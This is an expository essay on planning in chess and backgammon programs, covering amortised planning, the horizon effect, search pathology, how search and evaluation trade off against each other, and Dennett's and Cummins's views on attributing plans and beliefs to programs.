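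The argument depends on an unstated assumption that two programs that always choose alike either both plan or both don't. Two children might both answer 56 when a teacher asks for seven times eight, one by remembering a table and the other by adding up seven eights. They would agree on every question in the table, but only one of them did any adding. Planning, in the sense of simulating and comparing, is likewise a matter of how a program gets its move, so two programs can always choose alike even if only one of them plans.

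The equivalence is also symmetrical, so the mathematics doesn't favour either direction of argument. Anyone who accepts the assumption could start by calling the deep search a planner and conclude that the lookup table plans too.

The difference in computation between the two programs shows in their moves once the rules or the goal change. Suppose a new rule forbids pawns to capture queens. The two-ply program generates Black's replies under the new rule, which no longer include the capture, and backs up +3 for move A from the harmless reply that remains, so it takes the knight. The program with −6 in its table still plays B and passes up a free piece. Now suppose instead that the goal changes and a queen is worth only 1 point. Black's best reply to A then leaves White at 3 − 1 = +2, so the searching program plays A as soon as someone edits that one number, whereas someone has to recalculate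 the −6 in the other program's table.

The contrast is less clear in real engines, which combine search with stored knowledge. An engine searching under the new rule accounts for the change only up to its search horizon. It scores the positions there with an evaluation function that a programmer or a training run fitted to the old rule.

New situations can have the same effect as new rules. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) built agents that could react or plan on their way to a goal. The reactive part was a group of neural networks that chose an action directly from the current state and had been trained on only part of the range of situations. The planner could work out a sequence of actions from any state, taking time proportional to the sequence's length. A third component chose between the two, using the networks' uncertainty about the right action as one of its inputs. In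 tests across five navigation environments, the combined agent reached its goals sooner than one that always reacted or one that always planned.

A purely reactive agent fell short because its stored responses were worse in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. *World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their surroundings, describes a general trade-off in which search at the moment of choice takes more computation but copes better with unfamiliar states and can recover from errors in what the system has learned. A planner's learned model can also be wrong outside its training data, but Labiosa and Hanna cite earlier work in which learned models held up better than reactive policies.

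### Planning in advance

Researchers call it amortised planning when a system works out consequences ahead of time and stores the results for later use. The term comes from accounting, where a firm amortises a large cost by spreading it over many years. Amortised planning spreads the initial computation over all the decisions the system makes later.

Bellman's equation gives a simple way to compute the value of each state. The method starts with any values, puts them into the right-hand side of the equation, and uses the results as the new values. Each round of these updates, or backups, multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to cut the error to a hundredth. A program could do the backups inside a deep search before every action, or do the same backups once for all states and choose greedily from then on, and the only difference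 would be when the backups happen.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls doing the work beforehand "background planning", as opposed to "decision-time planning". AlphaZero's training combines the two, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares it to policy iteration, which alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and replacing it with the policy that is greedy on those estimates. In exact policy iteration, each new policy is at least as good as the last. In AlphaZero, the value network makes the estimates, tree search improves the policy, and retraining stores the improvement in the network. The next search then starts from a better evaluation that already contains some of what earlier searches found.

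Several systems from 2026 apply the idea to simulated robots, and their results show that success rates reveal little about the method. *LePlanner* (2026) compares a controller trained to produce good actions quickly with a search planner, which tries out many action sequences in a learned model and refines the best ones. In one task, pushing a T-shaped block into position, the trained controller succeeded 88% of the time and the search planner 90% when both carried out five blocks of actions before planning again. When they replanned after every block of actions, the controller succeeded 94% of the time and the search planner 34%, so the search planner was much more sensitive to this setting. *LePlanner* concludes that success alone does not distinguish the two kinds of planner, and instead compares how much computation each decision takes.

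Amortisation is also seldom complete. *LeFlow* (2026) describes a system that learns from recorded behaviour what a good path towards a goal looks like, instead of solving each new pair of start and goal from scratch. This cut planning time roughly tenfold. The system still generates several paths for each decision and runs them through its model to pick one. This check proved essential, because without it some plans were physically impossible. The system in *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) searches even less. One network proposes a few actions, another predicts the situation they would lead to, the first proposes the next few actions from there, and so on up to a fixed length. The system uses a transition model to produce a sequence of actions aimed at a goal, but it simulates only one future and never compares it with another. It would therefore not count as planning under a definition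 that requires choosing among simulated alternatives.

### Who did the planning?

Suppose a program spends Monday computing backed-up values for every position in a small game, and on Friday a second program wins games by looking those values up. The natural description is that the planning happened on Monday and the second program used the result. It would be odd to say that no planning went into Friday's wins, or that the second program planned them when it only read a table.

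The classification is less clear when a person writes the evaluation. Geffner distinguishes three ways of settling what a system should do next: a programmer can work out the answer and write it down, the system can learn it from trial and error or from examples, or the system can derive it from a model of its actions and goals. He calls only the last planning. The traditional chess evaluation belongs with the first, but Shannon did not work out the moves themselves. He took a generalisation from a great many games, that doubled pawns are usually weak, and gave that weakness a number. When an engine avoids doubled pawns on move 23, it does so in a position no designer has considered. It would therefore be too generous to credit the designer with a plan for the game, although the designer may well have planned how to build a program that wins.

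The same difficulty arises for a training process. AlphaZero trained by simulating games against itself under the rules and using the outcomes to improve its policy, which is planning in the broad sense used in reinforcement learning. After a few moves of a new game, though, the network will usually be scoring a position that never came up in training. It estimates the value from what it learned from other positions, whereas a lookup table only returns what somebody computed for that exact position. If the network then greedily plays a good move, none of the extensive planning done in training was about that move.

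There may also have been no planning at any stage. In Q-learning, a standard model-free method, an agent acts, sees the reward and the next state, and moves its stored value for that action a little towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. If it tries every action in every state often enough, and reduces the size of its corrections at a suitable rate, the stored values converge on Q*. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out, the agent never has to estimate the probability that an action leads to a given state. It learns from the consequences of many actions without predicting them. Psychologists use a similar idea, cached values, to explain habits in people.

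"Amortised planning" is thus a claim about how a system's values were produced, and it would be wrong for a system trained purely by Q-learning. One can't tell from the finished values whether any planning took place, because two programs might store identical values, one set from simulated play and the other from trial and error, and choose the same actions.

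## What deeper search and better evaluation each contribute

A table of exact values could replace any amount of search, but no chess program has one. Chess programs instead rely on a search that stops early and an evaluation function that makes mistakes. A program that stops searching too soon may give up pieces to delay a loss it can't prevent. Some kinds of evaluation error can even make a deeper search choose worse moves than a shallow one.

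### Losses pushed over the horizon

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world champion of correspondence chess, named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). His doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), works through an example.

A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but then Black advances another pawn to c4 and traps it. Any club player can see that the bishop is lost. Berliner's imagined program searches three plies and then follows captures until there are none worth making. It tries the retreat, finds the pawn advance, and calculates that White can get at most one pawn for the bishop, a net loss of 2 points on Shannon's values.

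Then the program tries pushing a pawn to e5, where it attacks a black knight. Black's best reply is to take the pawn. White retreats the bishop to b3, which uses up the three plies. No capture in that position wins the bishop, so the program counts it as saved and scores the line at −1. Since −1 is better than −2, the program gives up the pawn.

On the next turn the bishop is still trapped. Berliner expected the program to trade a rook for a bishop, since that again delays the pawn advance past the point where the search stops. He had watched programs keep delaying like this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

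*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020; first published in 1983) gives a won position in which many programs of the time would sacrifice four pawns, one after another, to delay the loss of a rook, and end up with a draw. When Friedel republished the article, he wanted readers to try the position against a live engine, but the modern engine won easily even with a thousandth of a second per move.

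The standard remedy is quiescence search, which grew out of Shannon's advice to let a position settle before scoring it. Past the search horizon, the side to move can usually either accept the static score or make a capture, and then the other side has the same choice. The extra search takes little computation because most positions offer few captures.

The trapped bishop shows the weakness of the remedy, because Black's threat was a pawn advance, which a search limited to captures never examines. Programmers can add checks or attacks on trapped pieces, but every kind of move they add makes the extra search larger. Richard Greenblatt's program of 1967 instead extended each new best line by another two plies to check that its advantage remained. That would expose the trick with the e-pawn but not a threat that takes two moves to carry out, and Berliner concluded that shifting the horizon could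 never be an adequate cure.

He also described a positive form of the effect, in which a program takes a small gain because a larger one is too far ahead for its search to reach. In one of his positions, White can push a pawn to the seventh rank at once and win a knight in exchange for it. White could instead make a quiet bishop manoeuvre, after which Black cannot stop the pawn from becoming a queen. A three-ply search finds only the win of the knight. Berliner thought the remedy here was knowledge, such as recognising that White can drive the defending knight away.

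He thought such failures meant the usual design was near its limit. The best programs searched about five plies and had hardly improved between 1968 and 1973, while he estimated that a master has to look at least 14 plies ahead once a game. This forecast was wrong. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) names deeper minimax trees, which faster hardware made possible, as a key reason for the success of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997.

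### When looking further makes play worse

Around 1980 the computer scientist Dana Nau found a large class of games in which a deeper search consistently chooses worse moves. Nearly everyone who wrote game-playing programs had assumed it would choose better ones. Nau called these games pathological, and in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (1983) he compared two artificial games that differ in only one way.

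In a P-game, the computer marks each square of a board independently at random as a win for one player or the other. The players take turns cutting what remains of the board into equal strips and keeping one strip, until a single square decides the game. An N-game has the same moves, but the computer assigns +1 or −1 at random to every possible move, and the mark on a square depends on the sum of these values along the path to it. Positions reached by mostly the same moves therefore tend to be about equally strong.

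The evaluation function in both games was the proportion of remaining squares that favour the player. Nau had the program choose between a winning move and a losing one, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in 3,200 random games of each kind, with seven moves left and five options at each move.

| Search depth in plies | P-game | N-game |
|---|---|---|
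| 1 | 59.4 | 96.9 |
| 2 | 56.6 | 99.2 |
| 3 | 55.9 | 99.2 |
| 4 | 55.5 | 99.6 |
| 5 | 53.8 | 99.8 |

At six plies both columns reach 100, because the evaluation function is exact one move before the end. Up to that point, each extra ply in the P-game brings the program's accuracy closer to that of guessing. With only two options at each move, deeper search instead raises accuracy in the P-game, from 76.2% at one ply to 81.1% at five.

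A simplified calculation shows how minimax can destroy information. Suppose that an evaluation function calls every position either good or bad for White, that it calls a position at the horizon good with probability x, and that these verdicts are independent. Each player has b moves. White, moving last before the horizon, needs one good position among b and finds one with probability 1 − (1 − x)^b. Black moves before that and will avoid a good position for White if possible, so all b of Black's options have to be good. Over the two plies, x turns into

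[1 − (1 − x)^b]^b.

With b = 2 and x = 0.5, the probability of a good verdict rises to 0.56 after two plies, 0.65 after four, 0.77 after six, 0.90 after eight and above 0.99 after twelve. At that depth almost every move looks good, so the program has to choose at random among moves that may differ greatly. If x is below about 0.38, the probability falls towards zero and every move looks bad. Nau proved more generally that ties become almost certain as the search deepens, provided that each position offers enough moves and the scores depend only weakly on one another.

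The earlier bound on losses can't rule this out, because it applies only to problems with a discount.

Chess avoids the pathology mostly because a single move changes little on the board, even though having about 35 moves per position ought to make it vulnerable. If White is a rook ahead, White will still be a rook ahead in most of the positions that could follow, and the evaluation function will be roughly right about nearly all of them. Similarity between neighbouring positions had the same effect in the N-game. In *Pathology in Heuristic Search*, Luštrek (2008) built chess-like dependence into a model game and found that the pathology disappeared.

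Chess games can also end early. Judea Pearl, who invented the P-game, calculated that for a class of such games the evaluation error would have to fall by more than half with each extra ply to avoid pathology. Scattering early endings through the tree removed the pathology. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested this by running one program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search harmed play when the function could detect wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it could detect them at various levels. A deeper chess search likewise reaches checkmates, whose value is certain.

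The number of possible scores also matters. Luštrek notes that each round of minimax discards the highest and lowest values, so a function with few possible scores soon has only two left, as in the calculation above. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) combined these explanations in *When is it better not to look ahead?* They found that pathology was worst when there were many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and few distinct scores. Chess as a whole was not pathological, but looking further could hurt in some chess endings and some variants of the board game Kalah.

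### What search adds to a fixed network

An experimenter can measure the effect of search by keeping the evaluation fixed and varying only the amount of search. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-type program from scratch in two and a half days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The finished network then played Stockfish 13 at several search budgets. Stockfish could examine only a fixed number of positions per move, and its rating at each limit came from an earlier calibration. Each match had 100 games, with each side playing both colours from 50 openings.

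| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

A search here means one trip down the tree to a new position. The network is the same in every row, so none of the 1,593-point gain comes from further training. The returns diminish steeply as the number of searches grows. The first hundred searches give an expected score of about 0.99 against the version without search, while the last tenfold increase gives about 0.69 against the version with a tenth as many searches.

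The first gain comes from the network's value estimates as well as look-ahead, since the policy-only player uses neither. At the two largest budgets, the program explored several branches at once, choosing where to look next before earlier results were in. This is faster but makes each search less well informed, so the last two gains may be smaller than they would have been with a sequential search.

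Braun also trained a smaller network, with about a thirteenth as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to imitate the large one. The small network reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, while the large one reached 2,925 with only 1,000. In this range, using the better network helped roughly as much as a hundredfold increase in searches, although each search with the small network takes less arithmetic.

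### Training a network on Stockfish's scores

The opposite experiment removes the search and improves the evaluation as far as possible. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues built a dataset called ChessBench. They took the positions from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing.

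The researchers converted each Stockfish score into a percentage chance of winning and divided the range from 0 to 100 into 128 bins. They then trained a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, to predict the right bin from a position and a move. Their largest version had 270 million parameters. It rates every legal move and plays the one with the highest rating, without examining the opponent's replies. This is amortised planning in a nearly literal sense, because Stockfish's searches produced the training scores.

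The network could not have succeeded by memory alone. It solved 95.4% of a test set of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. It included three forms each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. In the policy form, the program plays the move that its network rates most probable. In the value form, it scores the position after each legal move and plays the move that leads to the best score. The third form runs a tree search with 400 simulations.

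| Program | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The 270-million-parameter transformer had an Elo rating of 2,299. Search added 440 points to Leela's value network and 478 to AlphaZero's. But Leela's value network, which is better than AlphaZero's, came within about 50 points of AlphaZero searching with 400 simulations, even though it looked only one move ahead.

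Stockfish scored 2,711 with 50 milliseconds per move, the same time it had used to label the training data. The transformer scored 412 points lower. Nearly doubling its size, from 136 to 270 million parameters, had added only 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether more scale would close the gap. They also warn against close comparisons between programs that differ in training and in how much of the game's history they receive.

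The same transformer earned a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs there, its rating was 2,299, which Ruoss and colleagues used to anchor their tournament scale. Elo ratings are meaningful only relative to the players who produced them, so the 2,895 rating can't be compared directly with the tournament ratings. It is higher than the tournament rating of Leela with 400 simulations, yet the transformer would be expected to score about 4% against that version of Leela.

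They suggest three reasons for the difference of almost 600 points. People tend to resign when they are clearly losing, whereas programs play on, and the transformer sometimes fails to win from winning positions. Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two groups' ratings may no longer be comparable. The transformer also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do. Nobody has measured how much each reason contributes.

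More recent networks have reached higher ratings without search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and adapts to how pieces move. They trained it on games Leela played against itself with search. On a scale that again fixes the older transformer at 2,299, theirs reached 2,374 by policy and 2,466 by value. The policy version needs less than a fiftieth of the arithmetic per move.

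They also compared it with an older Leela network of about the same size. Without search, the new network was nearly 300 points stronger. In the complete Leela engine, which uses search, the improvement was a little over 100 points. Search seems to have made up for much of the older network's weakness, although draws, which are more common between very strong engines, also compress the differences. The remaining advantage was enough for Leela to beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-engine knockout tournament.

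### Solving puzzles and winning games

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) found that puzzle accuracy and playing strength can move in opposite directions, although people often treat puzzle scores as a measure of both look-ahead and strength. They do so because a program that solves hard puzzles without search seems to be seeing ahead.

Researchers trained the released Chessformer network further by having it play itself, with no search at any point. The best versions gained about 17 rating points, and their accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to around 94.8%. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network for the same number of steps on the solutions to other puzzles. This version solved 96.8%, the highest figure in the study, but its rating fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

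Miłosz and colleagues attribute the collapse to the choice of training positions. The network learned from puzzles, where there is always a winning move, to find winning shots in positions that someone else had selected. It didn't learn to handle the positions its own play led to, and most positions in a real game have no winning move. ChessBench also shows a gap between puzzle-solving and playing strength, though a milder one. The 270-million-parameter transformer and Leela's policy network have almost identical tournament ratings, but the transformer solved 95.4% of the puzzles and Leela's policy network solved 88.6%.

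Forced mates show more clearly what is missing without search. The original Chessformer network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. A full search to nine plies finds every mate in five.

When the network chose the wrong move in a puzzle, the right one was its second choice 71% of the time. This may help explain why the first few hundred searches improve the results so much. Often a search only has to reverse a narrow preference between the network's top two moves.

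### Backgammon at three depths

Chess programs differ in so many ways that the benefit of an extra ply is hard to compare with that of a better evaluation. Backgammon allows a cleaner comparison. *PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) trained a network with 563,000 parameters entirely through self-play, then compared it with GNU Backgammon, an established open-source program, at matching search depths.

Backgammon programmers start counting plies after the player's own move. At "0 plies", a program scores the position after each legal move and picks the move with the best score, which chess programmers would call a one-ply search. Each further ply adds one player's turn to the search, with scores averaged over the 21 distinct dice rolls. The table shows error rates from 1,000 games of self-play at each setting.

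| Program | 0 plies | 1 ply | 2 plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PureTD | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| GNU Backgammon | 2.21 | 1.25 | 0.51 |

An error rate of 1 means that the program loses an average of 0.002 of the current stake per decision. Only two living players hold the highest human title, which requires a rate of 2.5 or lower. Search improved both programs and narrowed the gap between their error rates from 1.41 with no extra plies to 0.22 with two. These figures depend on evaluations by another program, eXtreme Gammon, so differences near the bottom of the scale should be read with some caution.

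Strehl also had the programs play each other over millions of games. Without any extra plies, PureTD won an average of 27 stakes per thousand games against GNU Backgammon searching one ply, and lost about 21 per thousand when GNU Backgammon searched two. PureTD's better network therefore more than made up for one ply of GNU Backgammon's search, but not for two. GNU Backgammon also took about four times as long per move as PureTD at one ply, and at least 75 times as long at two.

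### Equal ratings from different computations

In both games, a program can make up for weaker evaluation with more search, or for less search with better evaluation. Both substitutions have limits. Braun's last 90,000 searches per move added only 137 points, and the ChessBench transformer stayed far behind the engine that supplied its training scores.

Programs that work quite differently can therefore have about the same rating. Chessformer's value player, at 2,466, is about as strong as AlphaZero with 400 simulations, at 2,470, though the comparison is approximate because the ratings come from separate tournaments with a shared anchor. The value player scores the positions one move away, while AlphaZero builds a tree of hundreds of positions. Anyone who argues that a program must be planning because it plays at 2,470 has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to the value player,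 which never generates the opponent's replies.

A program's mistakes can be better evidence of how it searches than its rating. Friedel shows how to draw a lost position against a 1983 chess computer by refusing to capture a knight stuck in the corner. The machine gives up two pawns to postpone the capture, even though its opponent has just declined to make it. Such sacrifices are typical of a search that stops at a fixed depth. Mate problems can also expose a fixed depth, since a program that searched every line to nine plies would solve all mates in five but might do much worse at mates in six.

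Chessformer's accuracy falls gradually as the mates get longer, which rules out a complete search to that depth but not a partial one. A small, selective search would also miss more of the longer mates, whether it ran in a visible tree or within the network's computation, and the moves played would look much the same.

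## Plans that are attributed to a program but written nowhere in it

People who see only a program's moves still describe its plans, and some of their descriptions predict its moves well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Good players usually avoid this, because the opponent can bring less valuable pieces into play while attacking the queen. The criticism predicted the rival's play well, and opponents could count on chasing its queen around the board. Yet nothing in the rival program, at any level, meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

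Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes the story and first sets aside an explanation that would make it boring. The program might have a rule for adopting, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise in the opening, when that piece is the queen, the program would write down the goal of deploying the queen as it runs, although its programmer never did. Cummins assumes instead that the program never writes down any such goal, before or during the game. This makes it much less clear whether the plan belongs to the program or only to people's description of it.

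### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, used a chess computer to distinguish three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one traces the energy through the circuits until the machine prints a move, which would work in principle but take an absurd amount of work. From the design stance, one follows the program's instructions and assumes that nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, one works out the most reasonable move, given the goals of chess and the information the computer has, and predicts that the computer will play it. The information then counts as the computer's beliefs and the goals as its desires. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict by the first two methods.

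A predictor who takes the intentional stance can rarely single out one move. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, estimated that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so ruling out the rest already narrows the prediction a lot.

Without adjustment, the method would mispredict the queen program, because the most reasonable thing to do with a queen in the opening is usually to leave it on its starting square. Dennett advises starting with the assumption of perfect rationality and lowering the estimate as flaws appear. Attributing a single false belief about queens to the program is enough to correct the predictions. If a program had a different flaw in every type of position, its opponent would have to make so many corrections that studying the program's design would be no more work.

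By 1981 Dennett had turned this method of prediction into a theory of belief. On his view, a system believes something if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour and the belief appears in the interpretation that predicts best. By the same reasoning, the program has a plan to bring out its queen if attributing that plan to it gives the best predictions, whether or not anyone can find the plan in the code.

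### Usefulness and truth

Dennett at one time seemed content for ascribed beliefs to be useful without being true. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes him calling them "idealized fictions" that serve to predict action. Stich also retells Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, built to act like a woman called Mary. Ruth runs the same program as Mary, while Sally gets the same results by a different computational strategy. Anyone who knows Mary's beliefs and desires can predict the actions of all three. A chess program that searches deeply and one that looks up the same values in a table differ in the way Ruth and Sally do. The intentional stance fits both programs equally well, so it can't establish that a program simulates the consequences of its moves.

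In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a fuller answer to the objection that such attributions are merely useful. He takes a picture of 900 dots in which blocks of ten black and ten white dots alternate, apart from a few strays. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, while sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows the data to be described more briefly than by listing every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

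Dennett's example is a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. The computer would occupy trillions of cells. One could predict its next move either by applying the rule to every cell for a few hundred thousand steps or by looking at the chess position and working out White's best move. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly, but it takes a tiny fraction of the work. He thinks it could not save so much work unless there were a real pattern to exploit.

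Part of the 1971 case is now out of date, because the surest way to predict Stockfish's next move is to run a second copy on the same position with the same settings, which requires no assumptions about what Stockfish believes or wants. Dennett had already answered a similar objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians able to predict human beings from physics alone. Dennett replied that Martians who foresaw every movement of a stockbroker's fingers would still miss that many other movements would have placed the same order. Running a copy of the queen program would likewise predict queen to h5 in one game and queen to f3 in another, but someone would still have to notice what the two games had in common.

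There may be more than one such pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman differently. Both predict her well but go wrong on different occasions, and each treats the failures as noise. He accepts that there may then be no fact about which of them is right. In chess, one spectator might say that a program likes early queen moves, and another that it likes attacking with whatever pieces are available. If both could make money betting on its moves, Dennett would accept both descriptions.

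Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that this notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate, and that Dennett avoids discussing exactly how beliefs relate to more physical levels of description. The objection has some force for chess programs, because a programmer can often settle the spectators' dispute by opening the code and finding a large bonus for attacking moves.

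### Lecterns and thermostats

Dennett's test also seems to let in far too much, but he excludes cases where the intentional stance adds no predictive power. His own example is the lectern he is speaking from. If we suppose that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, the stance correctly predicts that it won't move. But everyone already knew it wouldn't move, and the beliefs were chosen to fit.

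Thermostats are harder to exclude. Dennett is willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, but he treats those beliefs as having little specific content. With a different sensor and a different switch, the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it ties its states to heat. If engineers gave it several ways to detect cold and let it choose and buy its own fuel, it would suit fewer other jobs, and its states would be more definitely about heating a room. Dennett sees no point in this progression at which real representation suddenly begins.

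This is a reasonable defence if belief comes in degrees, but a plan needs more than a minimal belief. Someone who ascribes a plan should be able to predict something about the order of the steps, or about what the system will do when one of them fails. The remark about the queen meets this standard rather poorly, since it gives a piece and a rough time but no purpose, and it describes a bad habit at least as well as a plan.

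Dennett also distinguished predicting a system from explaining it. In 1971 he wrote that a theorist who calls something inside a system a "message" or a "command" takes out a loan of intelligence, because something has to understand the message. The theorist repays the loan by describing a mechanism that does the job without an understander inside it. A theorist can do this fully for a conventional chess program, because its instructions can be read.

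### Three programs with the same bad habit

Cummins agrees that it is often useful to describe a system in terms of beliefs it doesn't explicitly represent. He objects to doing so without asking how the description relates to what the system does explicitly represent. He calls information that a system has without containing any symbol for it "inexplicit information", and he shows how three kinds of it could produce the queen habit.

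His first kind is implicit in the flow of control, the order in which a program carries out its instructions. A program that looks for faults in circuits might check the capacitors only after verifying that the power supply works. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, the power supply must be working, even if nothing in memory records this. A chess program might similarly consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other piece has an acceptable move. The programmer may have meant this to keep the queen on its starting square early in the game. But if the evaluation function was designed for the later stages and gives high scores to aggressive moves, few opening moves will score well enough, and the program will keep turning to the queen.

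Information can also be implicit in the environment. Cummins could direct a visitor to his house by counting turnings and ending at a particular parked car. The directions would not mention his address, and nobody could work out where he lives without following them on the ground or on a good map. In chess, the opponent's play is part of the program's environment. Suppose a program has poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. The program's queen then comes out early in game after game, but only the opponents have the goal of drawing it out.

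In the last case the program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". The programmer presumably believed this was good advice. The program carries out the instruction without representing it, and Cummins compares it to a rubber band, which doesn't consult a rule about stretching when someone pulls it. Although the program's text may well be stored in a file, the chess program doesn't read that file; the software that runs it does.

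An opponent could describe all these programs, and the boring one from the beginning, in the words Dennett heard, even though the programs would need different fixes.

| Source of the habit | A change that would keep the queen at home |
|---|---|
| A goal of deploying the highest-rated piece | Rate another piece above the queen |
| The order in which the program considers its pieces | Lower the score that an opening move needs |
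| Good opponents' answers to its tactics | Find opponents who leave the knights alone |
| An instruction to deploy the queen early | Delete the instruction |

The designer's remark is a good guide to how any of the four programs will play under familiar conditions, but it doesn't indicate that the third might keep its queen on its starting square against a beginner.

### What belief requires

Cummins doesn't think any of his three programs believes it should get its queen out early. For him, a system believes something only if it contains a representation of it, can use that representation as a premise in reasoning, and can assess it against evidence. He leaves open whether belief requires anything more.

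He illustrates the second condition with an appliance that won't start. A novice who believes that an unplugged appliance won't start can infer that the plug needs checking. An expert may skip the inference and follow the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug", but that rule covers only this situation. The novice is slower but can draw other conclusions from the same belief, for instance that pulling the plug will stop a mixer that won't switch off.

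A chess program can satisfy all three conditions for the position on the board, but it satisfies none of them for an instruction that it merely executes. The program stores where the pieces stand and works out moves from that information, and if it learns, it can also check some of what it represents against evidence.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who argued that people think in an inner language of thought, also makes belief depend on explicit representation. Dennett attributes to Fodor what he calls "industrial-strength Realism", the view that beliefs are real only if the pattern people see in behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain, something like sentences in that language. On this view, behaviour looks untidy because various errors obscure a quite clean underlying process.

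Dennett replies that order in behaviour needn't come from stored rules. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, and no bird has to represent those principles, because natural selection favoured wings that worked. (He did expect some version of the language of thought to prove correct for people, since he couldn't imagine how else a finite brain would cope with an almost unlimited range of new thoughts. He objected to treating it as obvious.)

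Fodor's requirement and Cummins's test both imply that the queen program lacks the belief. Cummins adds that the program still contains the inexplicit information, which helps explain its play. He thinks cognitive science has neglected such information in favour of what systems represent, even though a system can't act on its representations without instructions to execute.

### A bonus for doubled rooks

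Programmers also use evaluation bonuses to imitate strategy, and these raise the same questions. Suppose White has rooks on a1 and d1, the d-file is open, and the evaluation function adds 0.3 for two rooks on the same open file. White can double the rooks in three plies by moving the d1 rook to d2 and, after Black's reply, the a1 rook to d1. A one-ply program with this bonus doubles its rooks only when a single move puts the second rook on the file. A three-ply program can find both moves, and if Black guards d2, it may find a route through d3 instead.

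A spectator would say that the three-ply program plans to double its rooks. The program does store the moves of such a plan, in its principal variation. Engines commonly search to one depth, then to the next, trying the best line from the previous search first. If the deeper search finds a better reply for Black, the engine replaces the line. The principal variation therefore meets Cummins's test fairly well, because it is a stored representation that guides further calculation and that the engine revises when it finds new evidence.

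The program doesn't record the aim behind the moves. To award the bonus, it has to detect that two rooks share an open file, so it briefly represents that fact. It then adds 0.3 to a total that also covers material, pawns and other features, and the search passes back only the total. A line that ends at +0.45 might get that score from the rooks or from a weak black pawn. According to Dennett's *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made a similar complaint in 1974, that the executive part of a typical chess program had too little access to the routines that evaluated lines of play. With only the total, the executive can't infer that doubling the rooks has become pointless because the file is about to close.

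The bonus isn't a plan, because it contains no steps and the program can't use it as a premise. It isn't the designer's plan for the game either, just as Shannon's penalty for doubled pawns wasn't, since the designer only had the general opinion that doubled rooks are good. Sometimes the designer doesn't have even that opinion. Programmers often let a tuning program set such numbers by trying different values and keeping those that win more games, so 0.3 may not be anyone's estimate. The tuning program tests the bonus against evidence, but during a game the engine just adds it, much as Cummins's chess program just executes instructions that other software reads from a file.

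"Disposition" is a more accurate word, although Cummins's example of a rubber band makes it sound too simple. Unlike a rubber band, which stretches in only one way, the engine can reach the doubled rooks by several routes and will give up the attempt if it would lose a pawn. The bonus is best described as a standing preference for one kind of position. Search turns that preference into a sequence of moves suited to the position on the board, which is why the result looks so much like a plan.

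A programmer can check how much the preference contributes by setting the bonus for doubled rooks to zero and replaying the games. If the engine still doubles its rooks, the search was probably finding some other gain, such as a pawn, and the spectator was wrong about its aim. A neural network has no single number for doubled rooks to set to zero, so researchers need other experiments to look for aims inside it.

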